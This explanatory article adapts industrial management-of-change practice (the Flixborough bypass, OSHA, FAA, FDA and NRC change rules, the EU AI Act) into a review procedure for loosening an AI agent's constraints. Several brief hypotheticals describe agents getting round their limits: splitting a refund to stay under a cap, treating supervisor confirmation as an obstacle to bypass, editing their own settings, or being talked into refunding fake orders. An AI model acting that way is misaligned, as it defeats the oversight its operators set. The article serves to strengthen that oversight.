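# Management of Change in Process Safety, Aviation and Medical Devices as a Template for Updating AI Agents' Constraints

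## What management of change is and what constrains an AI agent

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure under which an organization describes a proposed change, reviews it for hazards and authorizes it before making it. Chemical plants use it under that name, and airlines and makers of medical devices have their own versions. The change often affects a safeguard, which is a device, rule or procedure that prevents an accident or reduces its harm.

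An AI agent is an AI model that can act by itself, such as by running code, sending messages or spending money. Its safeguards are its constraints, meaning anything that limits what it may do. People who run agents regularly want to loosen these constraints, and the industrial procedures are one possible template for deciding when they should.

### The Flixborough bypass

The best-known change that needed such a procedure and had none led to the explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974. One section of the works passed cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm² (roughly 8.5 atmospheres). Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed by gravity, and short pipes with flexible steel bellows connected the reactors.

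On the evening of 27 March, staff found reactor 5 leaking. The next morning the plant manager saw a crack about six feet long, according to *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official Court of Inquiry's report. Managers and engineers met that day and decided to remove reactor 5, connect reactor 4 to reactor 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart.

The works engineer had left early in the year and the company had not yet replaced him. An engineer with electrical qualifications was coordinating the department, and nobody on site had both the mechanical training and the rank to stop the job. The staff knew they could call a senior engineer employed by a subsidiary of one of the owners, but they did not. Those at the meeting thought the bypass was routine plumbing. One engineer did worry about restarting, but his concern was the unexplained crack, which left him little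 attention for the pipe.

The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because reactors 4 and 6 stood at different heights, the pipe had to be a dog-leg, with a sloping middle section and a bend at each end. Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe would hold the pressure. They made no calculations for the bent shape, and their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned against putting two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support.

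The missing calculation is short. Pressure *P* acting on the cross-section *A* of the bellows pushes on each end of the pipe with a force *PA*, here about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two forces line up and cancel, but in the dog-leg they were parallel and a distance 2*e* apart, so they produced a turning moment of *PA* × 2*e*. Sideways forces *F* at the two bellows, whose centers were 2*L* apart, had to balance this moment, so *F* × 2*L* = *PA* × 2*e*, or *F* = *PAe*/*L*. The Court put *F* at about 2.8 tonnes, whereas bellows in normal service should carry no sideways force.

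Before restarting, staff filled the plant with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks. The relief valves, which release excess pressure, were set to open at 11 kg/cm². A test to the British Standard would have gone above that pressure and, in the Court's judgment, would almost certainly have broken the bypass assembly. By 1 April the section was running again, and the bypass held for two months. The plant shut down on 29 May to repair a different leak. During the restart on 1 June, the bypass was exposed to more severe pressure and temperature than ever before, though no higher than careful operators could be expected to permit. It ruptured, and at about 4.53 pm the escaping vapor exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses.

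The bypass disabled the relief valves as a safeguard, although nobody had touched the valves themselves. They could protect the plant only if it held together up to the pressure at which they were set to open. Robin Turney's retrospective for engineers, *Flixborough 50 Years On*, cites calculations that the bellows would probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below that setting.

The trigger for the rupture that day is less certain. Ralph King, an industrial chemist, later proposed that water had mixed with hot cyclohexane and flashed into vapor, and laboratory work commissioned in 2000 confirmed that such mixing can raise the pressure by almost 4 bar. The UK Health and Safety Executive's summary, *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, still mentions a possible earlier fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe, a theory the Court examined at length and rejected. The case against the bypass holds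 under either theory. King himself thought a well-built plant would probably have withstood the pressure rise.

The bypass was the last of several changes. Staff had earlier sprayed nitrate-treated cooling water on the equipment to dilute small leaks, and the nitrates caused the crack in reactor 5. In late 1973 they switched off the reactor stirrers to save power, saw no loss of efficiency and left them off, which one later writer believes contributed to the disaster. The works engineer's departure was an organizational change. Turney notes that no MOC procedure was in use to catch any of these changes.

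The Court traced the disaster at an otherwise sound plant to "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original equipment, and that a competent person inspect hazardous pressure systems after any significant modification and before they are used again. It also argued that if the managers had waited to inspect the other reactors, the plant would have stood idle for several days, the bypass would not have been a rush job, and someone would probably have noticed at least part of the problem.

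The Court absolved the people at Nypro of knowingly running a risk; they never saw that there was an engineering question to ask. The main argument for formal review is that it requires people to ask that question every time, whether or not anyone would have thought of it. The Court expected that such a combination of errors was very unlikely to recur, but US regulators were later less optimistic. The preamble to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) explains that many of the incidents the agency had reviewed resulted from some change to the process, and gives Flixborough as its example.

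### The American rule for chemical plants

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, regulates workplace safety. Its rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, section 1910.119 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), applies to processes holding more than a listed quantity of a dangerous chemical, or 10,000 pounds or more of certain flammable gases and liquids.

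Paragraph (l) requires employers to have and follow written procedures for managing change. These cover changes to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and any change to the surrounding facility that affects the process. The only exception is a replacement in kind, which is a swap that meets the original design specification. The procedures must ensure that five matters are addressed before any change. The table below turns each matter into a question about Flixborough and a question about a simple AI case, in which a customer-service agent may refund up to $50 without asking anyone and the proposed change would raise that limit to $100.

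| Matter to address before the change | Flixborough | The refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Why should a bent pipe between two bellows hold at 11 kg/cm²? | Why expect the agent to judge $100 refunds as well as $50 ones? |
| Impact on safety and health | What escapes if the pipe breaks, and who is nearby? | Who loses, and how much, if the agent is wrong or a customer deceives it? |
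| Modifications to operating procedures | Must operators keep the pressure lower during start-up? | Do the staff who check refunds need new instructions? |
| Necessary time period | How long will the bypass stay in place? | Is the higher limit for the holiday season or for good? |
| Authorization requirements | Who can approve this while the works engineer's post is vacant? | Can the support manager approve it, or does finance have to? |

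After a change is approved, the employer must inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks it affects. This must happen before the process, or the affected part of it, starts up. The employer must also update whatever the change has made out of date in the plant's safety information (for example, its diagrams or its safe limits for temperature and pressure) and in its operating procedures.

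Public comments on the draft shaped the wording of two of these provisions. Air Products and Chemicals, a gas company, objected that the opening sentence covered only physical changes, and argued that a revised operating procedure should get the same scrutiny as a revised pipe. OSHA agreed and added the word "procedures". This is probably the most useful word in the paragraph for an AI agent, since so many of the agent's constraints are text. Other commenters wanted to limit the training duty to operators. OSHA refused, reasoning that a maintenance worker who has not heard of a change may cause an accident by doing the job as before.

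The rule lists what an employer must address but sets no standard for an adequate answer. The procedure must cover authorization, but the rule doesn't specify who should authorize a change. Paragraph (l) also doesn't require the employer to send the change to OSHA, so the company approves its own changes.

### From request to close-out

How companies fill those gaps is largely a matter of industry practice. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives the general sequence in AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*:

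1. Someone who wants a change, the originator, submits a request.
2. Staff confirm that it is a real change and not a replacement in kind.
3. Qualified people, normally independent of the originator, look for ways the change could raise the risk. They may propose extra protective measures.
4. The organization authorizes the request, sends it back for amendment or rejects it. Final approval often comes from a designated person outside the review team.
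5. Workers carry out the change, and the organization informs or trains everyone it may affect before start-up.
6. Staff update the documents, having first sorted out which updates must come before start-up and which can wait.
7. Someone tracks the remaining tasks until all of them are complete.

This process produces a reviewed and authorized request that states which risk controls the change needs. According to AIChE, a low-risk operation may manage with a general policy and a few trained people, while a site with higher risks or an uncertain safety culture needs detailed written steps and closer supervision.

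### Aviation and medical devices

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, sets out its counterpart to MOC in Part 5 of title 14 of the CFR. The current text, in the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), covers airlines, commuter and on-demand operators, and many aircraft manufacturers. Existing commuter and on-demand operators have until 28 May 2027 to comply. Section 5.51 requires safety risk management whenever a company introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops an operational procedure. The company analyzes the system, identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of their effects, and designs controls where the risk is too high. It must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with a proposed control before implementing it. It must also specify which levels of management may accept a risk.

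Section 5.51 has a fourth trigger with no equivalent in OSHA's paragraph (l). If routine monitoring finds a new hazard or a control that isn't working, the same review begins, even if nobody has proposed a change. According to the FAA's guidance for operators, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), even a manual update starts the process, though the review of a new organizational chart may end with a checked box marked "no hazards identified". Part 5 adds to the FAA's existing approvals and doesn't replace any of them.

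The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and changes to them are controlled at two levels, the first of which is inside the company. The old quality rule required manufacturers to have procedures for the "review, and approval of design changes before their implementation", as quoted by MedTech Intelligence. On 2 February 2026 a new rule replaced it, described in the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, which adopts the international standard ISO 13485:2016 by reference. Design changes now come under clause 7.3.9 of that standard, according to the clause list in RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*. The reviewer must evaluate how a change affects the company's risk management and any parts and products already in process, according to *How ISO 13485:2016 section 7 changes impact your QMS*, a summary by the design firm StarFish Medical.

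In practice the duty has changed little. The FDA's question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation*, describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar when taken as a whole. One difference is that inspectors may now read a manufacturer's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule shielded from them.

The second level is review by the regulator. A separate regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), which the FDA quotes in its guidance, requires a manufacturer to submit a new premarket notification before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can approve smaller changes on its own. AI agents have no settled equivalent of this outside review, and most changes to their constraints are never reviewed outside the company that makes them.

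### The kinds of constraint on an AI agent

An inspector can walk up to most of a plant's safeguards, but an AI agent's constraints are spread across several pieces of software, often belonging to different companies.

| Constraint | Example | Where it sits | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rule | The model refuses to write malicious software | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | The developer, by further training; customers too, if the developer lets them train the model or publishes the weights |
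| Written instruction | "Never discuss another customer's order" | A text that the model reads before or during a task | The company deploying the agent, sometimes the user, and anyone else with write access to the text |
| Permission setting | The agent can read the order database but cannot alter it | The access controls of the account or computer the agent uses | The system's administrators |
| Filter | A program blocks outgoing messages that contain card numbers | Separate software between the agent and the outside world | The engineers who run that software |
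| Required human confirmation | A person must click before a payment goes out | The program that passes the agent's requests to its tools | That program's developers, and often the user, through an "always allow" button |
| Numerical limit | Refunds of at most $50 | A configuration file, or the payment service's own settings | Whoever manages the file or the account |

These constraints differ in how firmly they hold. A permission setting stops a forbidden action whatever the model attempts, provided the access controls work. A written instruction holds only as far as the model follows it. A trained rule is harder to review because it has no text to inspect. Training shifts what the model tends to do, and engineers find out what has changed by testing the model.

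They also differ in how quickly someone can change them. Retraining a model requires a budget and a team, while raising a number in a configuration file takes seconds. Even Nypro's hurried bypass took about 30 hours to fabricate, and any of the welders, fitters and scaffolders who worked on it might have asked about it. With a one-line edit, no one else has that chance. If the agent can edit its own instructions or settings, as a coding agent may, the change might not even need a person.

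### Relaxation and tightening

A change to a constraint is a relaxation if it lets the agent take new actions and still allows every action that was allowed before. It is a tightening if it removes some allowed actions and adds none. An action's description has to include its conditions, so "refund $80 without asking" and "refund $80 after a person confirms" count as different actions. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $100 is a relaxation because it adds every unconfirmed refund above $50 and up to $100, and removes nothing.

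Many real changes both relax and tighten a constraint. Suppose the company replaces "up to $50 for any customer" with "up to $200 for customers with a verified purchase". The agent can now give verified customers refunds between $50 and $200, but can no longer give unverified customers any refund. Even if someone presents this as a stricter rule, the newly allowed refunds need the review that a relaxation would get, because forbidding a $20 refund to one customer doesn't make a $200 refund to another any safer.

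Constraints also overlap. If each constraint *i* permits a set of actions *S*ᵢ, the agent can take only the actions in the intersection *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ. Raising the refund limit in the agent's written instructions to $100 therefore doesn't allow larger refunds while the payment service still blocks anything above $50. But the service's limit is now the only barrier to those refunds, so an administrator who later raises it for an unrelated reason will unknowingly allow them. A reviewer should compare the permitted actions before and after a change, both for the constraint being changed and for the agent as a whole.

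The reasons for relaxing a constraint are usually ordinary. If most refund requests are for $60 or $70, support staff spend their day confirming refunds they nearly always approve, and customers wait unnecessarily. But these routine cases are a poor guide to the rare one. A customer may find wording that persuades the agent to refund orders nobody placed. At the new limit, each success costs the company up to twice as much, and nobody reviews the request before the money goes out. Months of refunds without trouble would be no evidence against this risk, just as two months of running without trouble did not show that Nypro's pipe could hold at 11 kg/cm².

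## Deciding which changes need a review

The first step in managing a change is to screen it, which means deciding whether it needs a review. A screen can let a dangerous change through, as when the managers at Nypro mistook the bypass for routine plumbing. It can also send reviewers too many trivial changes. A team with 40 hours a month for reviews can spend four hours on each of 10 changes, but only 12 minutes on each of 200.

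In principle, a review is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a review costs $400 in staff time and catches half of the dangerous changes, and a dangerous change costs $1 million on average. The review pays for itself if the chance that the change is dangerous exceeds 400 / (0.5 × 1,000,000) = 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. Nobody knows that chance in advance, so in practice people screen changes with simpler questions.

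### Four tests in use

At chemical plants, a change needs a review unless it is a replacement in kind, such as a new pump that meets the old pump's specification. In an appendix to its rule, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 1910.119 Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, OSHA adds that running a process outside its written limits for pressure, temperature or flow also needs a review. If the effect of a change is minor and well understood, a checklist and one authorized person may be enough.

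This test is unreliable if the specification is incomplete. If the specification for a gasket gives its size and pressure rating but not its material, a gasket that dissolves in the plant's solvent would pass. Mistakes are also hard to find afterwards. OSHA (2006) says the MOC paragraph does not require a company to keep a file proving that a swap was in kind, although the company must keep its equipment information up to date.

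Aircraft makers sort changes by the size of their effect. Under section 21.93, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change to an approved design has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the company must give the FAA data showing that the changed areas comply with the regulations. For a minor change, the company can submit the data after approval. The FAA says the company that holds the design approval has to classify its own changes, but section 21.93 doesn't define "appreciable".

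For noise, the same section defines an "acoustical change" as any voluntary change that may make certain kinds of aircraft louder, apart from some listed exceptions. It sets no minimum increase.

For most moderate-risk medical devices, a change requires a new premarket notification to the FDA, known as a 510(k), if it "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a change that could have such an effect needs a submission even if the company's routine tests go perfectly.

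The FDA's main flowchart begins with the purpose of the change. If the manufacturer intends a significant improvement in safety or effectiveness, it probably needs a new 510(k), since the test covers good effects as well as bad ones. Otherwise the manufacturer works through separate charts for labeling, technology and materials. If no answer leads to a submission, it records its reasoning and keeps the record on file.

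The answers to some of the labeling questions also depend on whether a change relaxes or tightens a restriction. Relaxing one by relabeling a single-use device as reusable will probably require a submission, but the reverse probably won't, because the risks of using a device many times already include the risks of using it once.

Software has its own chart. The FDA counts every software modification as a design change, even if the company calls it a patch or a tweak, and gives four questions for deciding whether it needs a 510(k):

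1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect?
2. Does it only restore the device to the specification the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or make a new or modified control necessary to prevent such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect how the device performs its clinical job?

If the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, the company normally only has to document the change. If the answer to question 3 or 4 is yes, it normally has to make a submission.

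American nuclear plants have the most explicit test. Each plant has a safety analysis report describing its equipment, its procedures and the accidents its designers considered. Under eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator may depart from that description without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change leaves the technical specifications in its license alone and meets none of eight criteria. The operator needs a license amendment if the change would:

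- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analyzed;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make a new type of accident possible;
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any already analyzed;
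- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material; or
- depart from the calculation methods used in the safety analysis.

The last criterion prevents an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more favorable calculation. It exempts methods the NRC has approved for that use and altered methods whose results are conservative or essentially the same. An AI company could likewise make relaxing a constraint look safe by replacing the tests the agent had to pass, so changes to those tests should also need a review.

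The NRC rewrote the nuclear criteria in 1999 because operators and regulators had interpreted the earlier rule differently. "Minimal" still needs interpretation. In July 2026 the agency proposed letting operators use probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often accidents would happen, to show that an increase is minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC aimed to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

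In all four fields, the company itself decides whether a change needs a review. The fields differ in what the company compares the change with and what record it leaves if it decides against one.

| Field | Test | Basis of comparison | Record if the change passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Does the replacement meet the design specification? | The design specification | None required by the MOC paragraph |
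| Aircraft designs | Is there an appreciable effect on airworthiness? | Not stated in section 21.93 | Data that can reach the FAA after approval |
| Medical devices (510(k)) | Could it significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | The device as the FDA last cleared it | Reasoning in the company's files |
| Nuclear plants | Does it meet any of eight criteria? | The safety report, including the operator's own later changes | A written evaluation, with a summary sent to the NRC at least every 24 months |

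The nuclear record is the best model for AI agents. If staff write down why they decided a change didn't need a review, an auditor can later sample those decisions and find the wrong ones.

### The Equilon coking fire

A test for which changes need a review doesn't help if people don't realize they are making a change. On 24 November 1998, a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The refinery's coking unit turned heavy, tar-like oil into lighter fuels, which left a coal-like solid called coke in drums several stories high. Operators normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water before opening it. When the power failed, one drum was only about 7% full. Power returned after two hours and steam ten hours after that. By then, oil had started to solidify in the drum's inlet pipe, so operators could no longer inject steam by the normal route.

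The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) studied what followed. According to its *Management of Change*, the refinery had no written procedure for a partly filled drum, although it had dealt with one in 1996. Operators had added water to cool that drum, and when they opened it, water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended writing a procedure, but nobody finished one.

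The supervisor remembered 1996 and told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. The next morning he and the operators met, without an engineer, to decide how to empty it. The bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the drum's outer surface read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. The group decided they could safely open the drum after injecting some steam.

Only the material near the walls had cooled. The core was still hot enough to break down the oil and produce pressurized vapor. A heat calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool by itself. When the workers opened the drum, the vapor escaped and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

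As a precaution, the crew kept the number of people nearby to a minimum, and the workers removing the bolts wore breathing apparatus. But the crew treated the job as an operating problem, so nobody started a change review. They had time for one, because the power had failed about 37 hours before the fire. The CSB concluded that a team with operating, safety and engineering experience could have prevented the accident. It recommended that companies apply MOC to abnormal situations, set clear limits for normal operation and train staff to recognize when operations go outside those limits.

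An AI agent can leave normal operation without anyone editing its constraints. Suppose the payment service fails and a support manager tells the refund agent to compensate customers with discount codes until it recovers. The manager sees this as a workaround, but nobody has reviewed how the agent hands out discount codes. The company could prevent this by listing the tools, tasks and daily totals that its last review covered, and treating anything outside the list as a change. A program can check every action against that list, which is easier than relying on staff to notice.

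### How small changes add up

A screen can also fail even when it handles every change correctly by its own standard. High-risk medical devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval, a stricter process than the 510(k), and manufacturers submit later modifications as supplements to that approval. In *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements for implanted heart devices from 1979 to 2012, an average of about 76 supplements per original.

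Many of these supplements covered only manufacturing. Excluding manufacturing changes that didn't alter the design, approvals averaged 2.6 supplements per year (Healio, 2014). They stayed active for a median of 15 years, so an approval at that rate would accumulate roughly 40 such supplements. Rome and colleagues warned that minor changes may in some cases add up to a device substantially different from the one the FDA first approved.

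The FDA approved two defibrillator leads, the wires that connect the device to the heart, each as a supplement to an approval from the 1990s, without requiring clinical data. Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis lead in 2007 and St. Jude Medical recalled its Riata lead in 2011, after doctors had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of patients and investigators had linked them to several deaths.

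These examples are weaker evidence for accumulation than they seem. The FDA had reviewed each supplement, so it knew about the changes. Each failure may also have been caused by a single design change that should have gone through a clinical trial. In that case the error was in classifying that one change, and the number of earlier changes did not matter.

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 devices approved between 2008 and 2019, along with 10,776 supplements. One additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the recalls, because heavily used devices may attract both more modifications and more reports of problems. The study also found that 61% of design changes went through a track meant for minor changes, while device design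 was the most common cause of recall. This suggests that how changes are classified deserves at least as much attention as how many are made.

Whether a screen can detect accumulated changes depends on what it compares each new change with. Device makers using the 510(k) process must compare each modified device with the version the FDA last cleared, so earlier unreviewed changes count towards the threshold for a new review. The FAA similarly considers a design change together with all relevant earlier ones when deciding whether it is significant enough that it must meet the latest regulations.

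The nuclear rule is weaker on this point. Its baseline for comparison includes changes the operator has already made without NRC approval, so the baseline moves. NRC staff defined a "minimal" increase in accident consequences as up to 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit, with a further cap for some accidents. Reviewers of that definition asked for a better justification of the 10% figure and more discussion of incremental changes.

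If each change uses up 10% of the remaining margin, the fraction left after *n* changes is 0.9ⁿ. After seven changes it is 0.48, so over half the original margin has gone, even though each change was minimal. If the 10% allowance were measured from a fixed starting point instead, the first change would use all of it.

### Substantial modification and update opacity

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

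As passed in 2024, the Act set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the amended text for the dates that apply to them.

Most customer-service agents fall outside the high-risk category, and even for high-risk systems, the test doesn't cover every relaxation of a constraint. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives a move from "decision support" to "automated decision" as an example of a changed purpose, so removing a required human confirmation could be a substantial modification. Raising a numerical limit might affect neither the purpose nor compliance, and would then need no new assessment.

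Ferrario and Hatherley focus on changes below this threshold. They use "update opacity" to describe cases where a system gives a different output for the same input after an update and its users cannot tell why. Those users have learned from experience when to trust the system, and the update may make that experience misleading. A clerk who has approved hundreds of an agent's refund requests may keep clicking "approve" after a new model starts making different mistakes.

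Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, so the paper proposes two thresholds. The first separates levels of trustworthiness, and crossing it leads to reassessment or rollback. The second marks changes within a level that are large enough to tell users about. In a toy example, the top level requires accuracy above 0.9. A fall from 0.97 to 0.91 would stay within that level, but people relying on the system might still need to know. Because the 0.9 boundary is fixed, a series of small declines would eventually cross it. The proposal is conceptual, and each provider would choose what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

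### A screen for AI agents

A screen for changes to an agent's constraints could combine the direction tests used for aircraft noise and device labels with the fixed comparison used for 510(k) devices. Let *A*(*v*) be the set of actions that version *v* of the agent may take, each listed with the conditions under which it is allowed. Let *R* be the last fully reviewed version and *N* the proposed one. The change goes to review whenever *A*(*N*) contains an action that is not in *A*(*R*). This rule covers every relaxation from the reviewed version, including changes that relax some constraints and tighten others.

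A change that only tightens an agent's constraints needs just a record and a quick check for side effects. It can still do harm, for instance if the agent can no longer cancel a duplicate payment.

Giving every relaxation a full review would overwhelm the reviewers. A checklist may be enough for small, well-understood changes, as at chemical plants, but it is then essential to compare each change with the last fully reviewed setting. Suppose a manager may raise the refund limit by up to 20% using only a checklist. Starting at $50, four 20% increases take it to $60, $72, $86.40 and $103.68. If the manager compares each new limit with the previous one, all four increases qualify for the checklist. If the manager compares each with the last fully reviewed limit of $50, the second increase needs a full review because it brings the total rise to 44%.

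The drawback is that the list of differences grows until someone reviews the whole agent. Chemical plants have a similar problem and must update their entire hazard analysis at least every five years. An agent whose instructions change weekly would need a full review much more often.

Comparing allowed actions is straightforward for permission settings and numerical limits, which a program can read. It is harder when a constraint depends on the model's behavior. For example, three common changes can each relax a constraint without altering its wording.

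Suppose a company gives its refund agent a new tool for issuing store credit. The $50 refund limit is unchanged, but the agent can now give a customer $500 in credit without asking anyone. A reviewer who compares only the text of the constraints would miss this, but one who compares the actions the agent is allowed to take would see it. The reviewer must also consider combinations of tools. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but together they let the agent send those records to a stranger.

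A model upgrade leaves every instruction, permission and limit the same, but the new model may refuse fewer harmful requests or follow the instructions less strictly. It may also find gaps in the limits that an older model might have missed, such as splitting a $200 refund into four $50 payments to stay within the limit on each refund.

A new model can't be a replacement in kind, because no specification describes the old model's behavior fully enough for the new one to satisfy. Aviation has a suitable rule, which makes a design change automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FDA similarly warns that a complete rewrite of a device's core algorithm may need a new submission even if its claimed performance and risks stay the same. Every model upgrade should therefore get a full review that includes running the same tests on the old and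 new models. Different results can reveal that a constraint has been relaxed, but the tests cover only a sample of what the agent might do, so they can't rule this out. If the company rents its model from a developer, it also needs to be able to keep using a fixed version, or an upgrade may take effect before anyone has screened it.

A manager rewords an instruction from "Help customers with their orders" to "Do whatever it takes to resolve each complaint in one conversation". The rule that a supervisor must confirm refunds above $50 is unchanged, but the model may now treat waiting for the supervisor as a failure to resolve the complaint and look for a way around the rule.

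The FDA's approach to wording changes doesn't suit AI agents well. Clarifying a written software requirement probably needs no new 510(k) if the software works as before, because the document and the code are separate. An agent's instructions help determine its behavior, so even clarifying them can change what it does.

People misread short instructions too. In October 1998 a shift supervisor at the CONDEA Vista chemical plant in Baltimore left the night shift a one-line instruction to clear a blocked reactor with steam. The CSB found that he meant a short burst, but the night shift applied steam continuously. The reactor exploded, injuring four people.

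Each edit could trigger an automatic set of tests, so that people don't have to review every corrected comma. A person would review any edit whose wording weakens a rule or that allows new actions in the tests. The tests have to cover all the agent's constraints, including those far from the edited sentence. For the refund agent, one test might simulate an insistent customer asking for $51. Edits that pass would still be recorded, so that reviewers can consider them together at the next full review.

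## Reviewing the hazards of weakening a safeguard

When a change needs a hazard review, reviewers search systematically for the harm it could cause and estimate how likely and how bad that harm would be. They work from a description of the system before and after the change, the reason for the change, and the record of past incidents. They produce a list of hazards, the existing protection against each one, any extra protection the change needs, and an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all planned protection is in place.

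Weakening a safeguard can be harder to review than adding a machine. People expect a new machine to bring new hazards, so they look for them. But a safeguard may have prevented an accident for so long that nobody remembers the accident was possible.

### What-if questions and HAZOP

In a what-if analysis, people who know the system ask questions such as "What if the pump stops?" and work out the consequences. This is quick, but it only finds hazards that somebody thinks to ask about. At Nypro, nobody thought to ask about sideways forces on the bellows.

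A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) makes such questions harder to miss. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as a structured and systematic examination of a process to find problems that may endanger people or equipment or prevent efficient operation. A team divides the design into sections and writes down what each one is meant to do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each realistic combination, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing protection, and decides whether that protection is enough. For the Flixborough bypass, "more pressure" would have prompted the team to ask whether the pipe could hold until the relief valves opened.

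The same method works for the refund agent. Suppose its purpose is to refund the correct amount, once, to the customer who paid, and the company wants to raise the agent's limit from $50 to $100.

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect of the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent promises $80 and no money arrives | A new problem if the payment service still blocks refunds above $50 |
| More | The agent refunds $95 on a $60 order | A supervisor would previously have seen this refund |
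| As well as | The agent gives a refund and also sends a replacement | The double loss can now involve more expensive goods |
| Part of | The agent checks the order number but not whether the goods came back | A false claim can pay twice as much |
| Other than | The money goes to a card that didn't pay for the order | A stolen account is worth more to a thief |
| Before | The agent pays before the warehouse receives the return | The company has more money at risk while parcels are in transit |

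HAZOP depends on knowing what each part of the system is meant to do, so Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against using it for an AI coding agent. They also chose not to use failure mode and effects analysis, which works upward from the failure of each component, because accidents can arise from interactions between components even if none fails. These objections are weaker for a refund agent with one narrow task than for a coding agent that chooses its own steps.

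### Rating the risks

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) sets out much the same steps for changes to American air traffic control as Part 5 does for airlines, but in more detail. Reviewers describe the system, including its people, procedures and surroundings, and identify hazards along with the conditions that expose them, such as bad weather or heavy traffic. They analyze the existing protections and the possible effects, then assess each risk on a matrix. Finally, they treat the risk by adding protections or by narrowing or abandoning the change.

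The matrix has five columns for severity and five rows for likelihood. Severity runs from "minimal" through "minor", "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic", which means an accident with at least one death. A "major" event could become an accident if nobody acted, but leaves enough time to act. A "hazardous" event is a narrowly avoided accident or an accident that kills nobody. The FAA has two likelihood scales and uses the second for changes that affect a whole type of air traffic operation.

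| Likelihood | Chance per operation | How often it happens across the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | At least 1 in 1,000 | At least weekly |
| Probable | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Between weekly and every three months |
| Remote | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Between every three months and every three years |
| Extremely remote | From 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million | Between every three years and every 30 years |
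| Extremely improbable | Below 1 in 1 billion | Less than once in 30 years |

Each cell of the matrix gives a low, medium or high risk. The FAA can't make a high-risk change until it has reduced the risk. A catastrophic effect that is extremely improbable normally counts as medium risk, but it counts as high risk if a single failure could cause it.

Several of the manual's rules guard against optimism. Reviewers may count a protection as an existing control only if it is already operating and has proved effective. They must consider all credible effects, because a milder effect that happens often can be a greater risk than the worst one. They also can't treat a clean record as proof that the likelihood is zero, since the dangerous conditions may not have occurred yet.

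An AI company that borrows this matrix should choose its scale carefully. Suppose an agent handles a million requests a day and makes a certain mistake once in 10 million. The mistake is "remote" on a per-request scale but "probable" on a calendar scale, because it happens every ten days.

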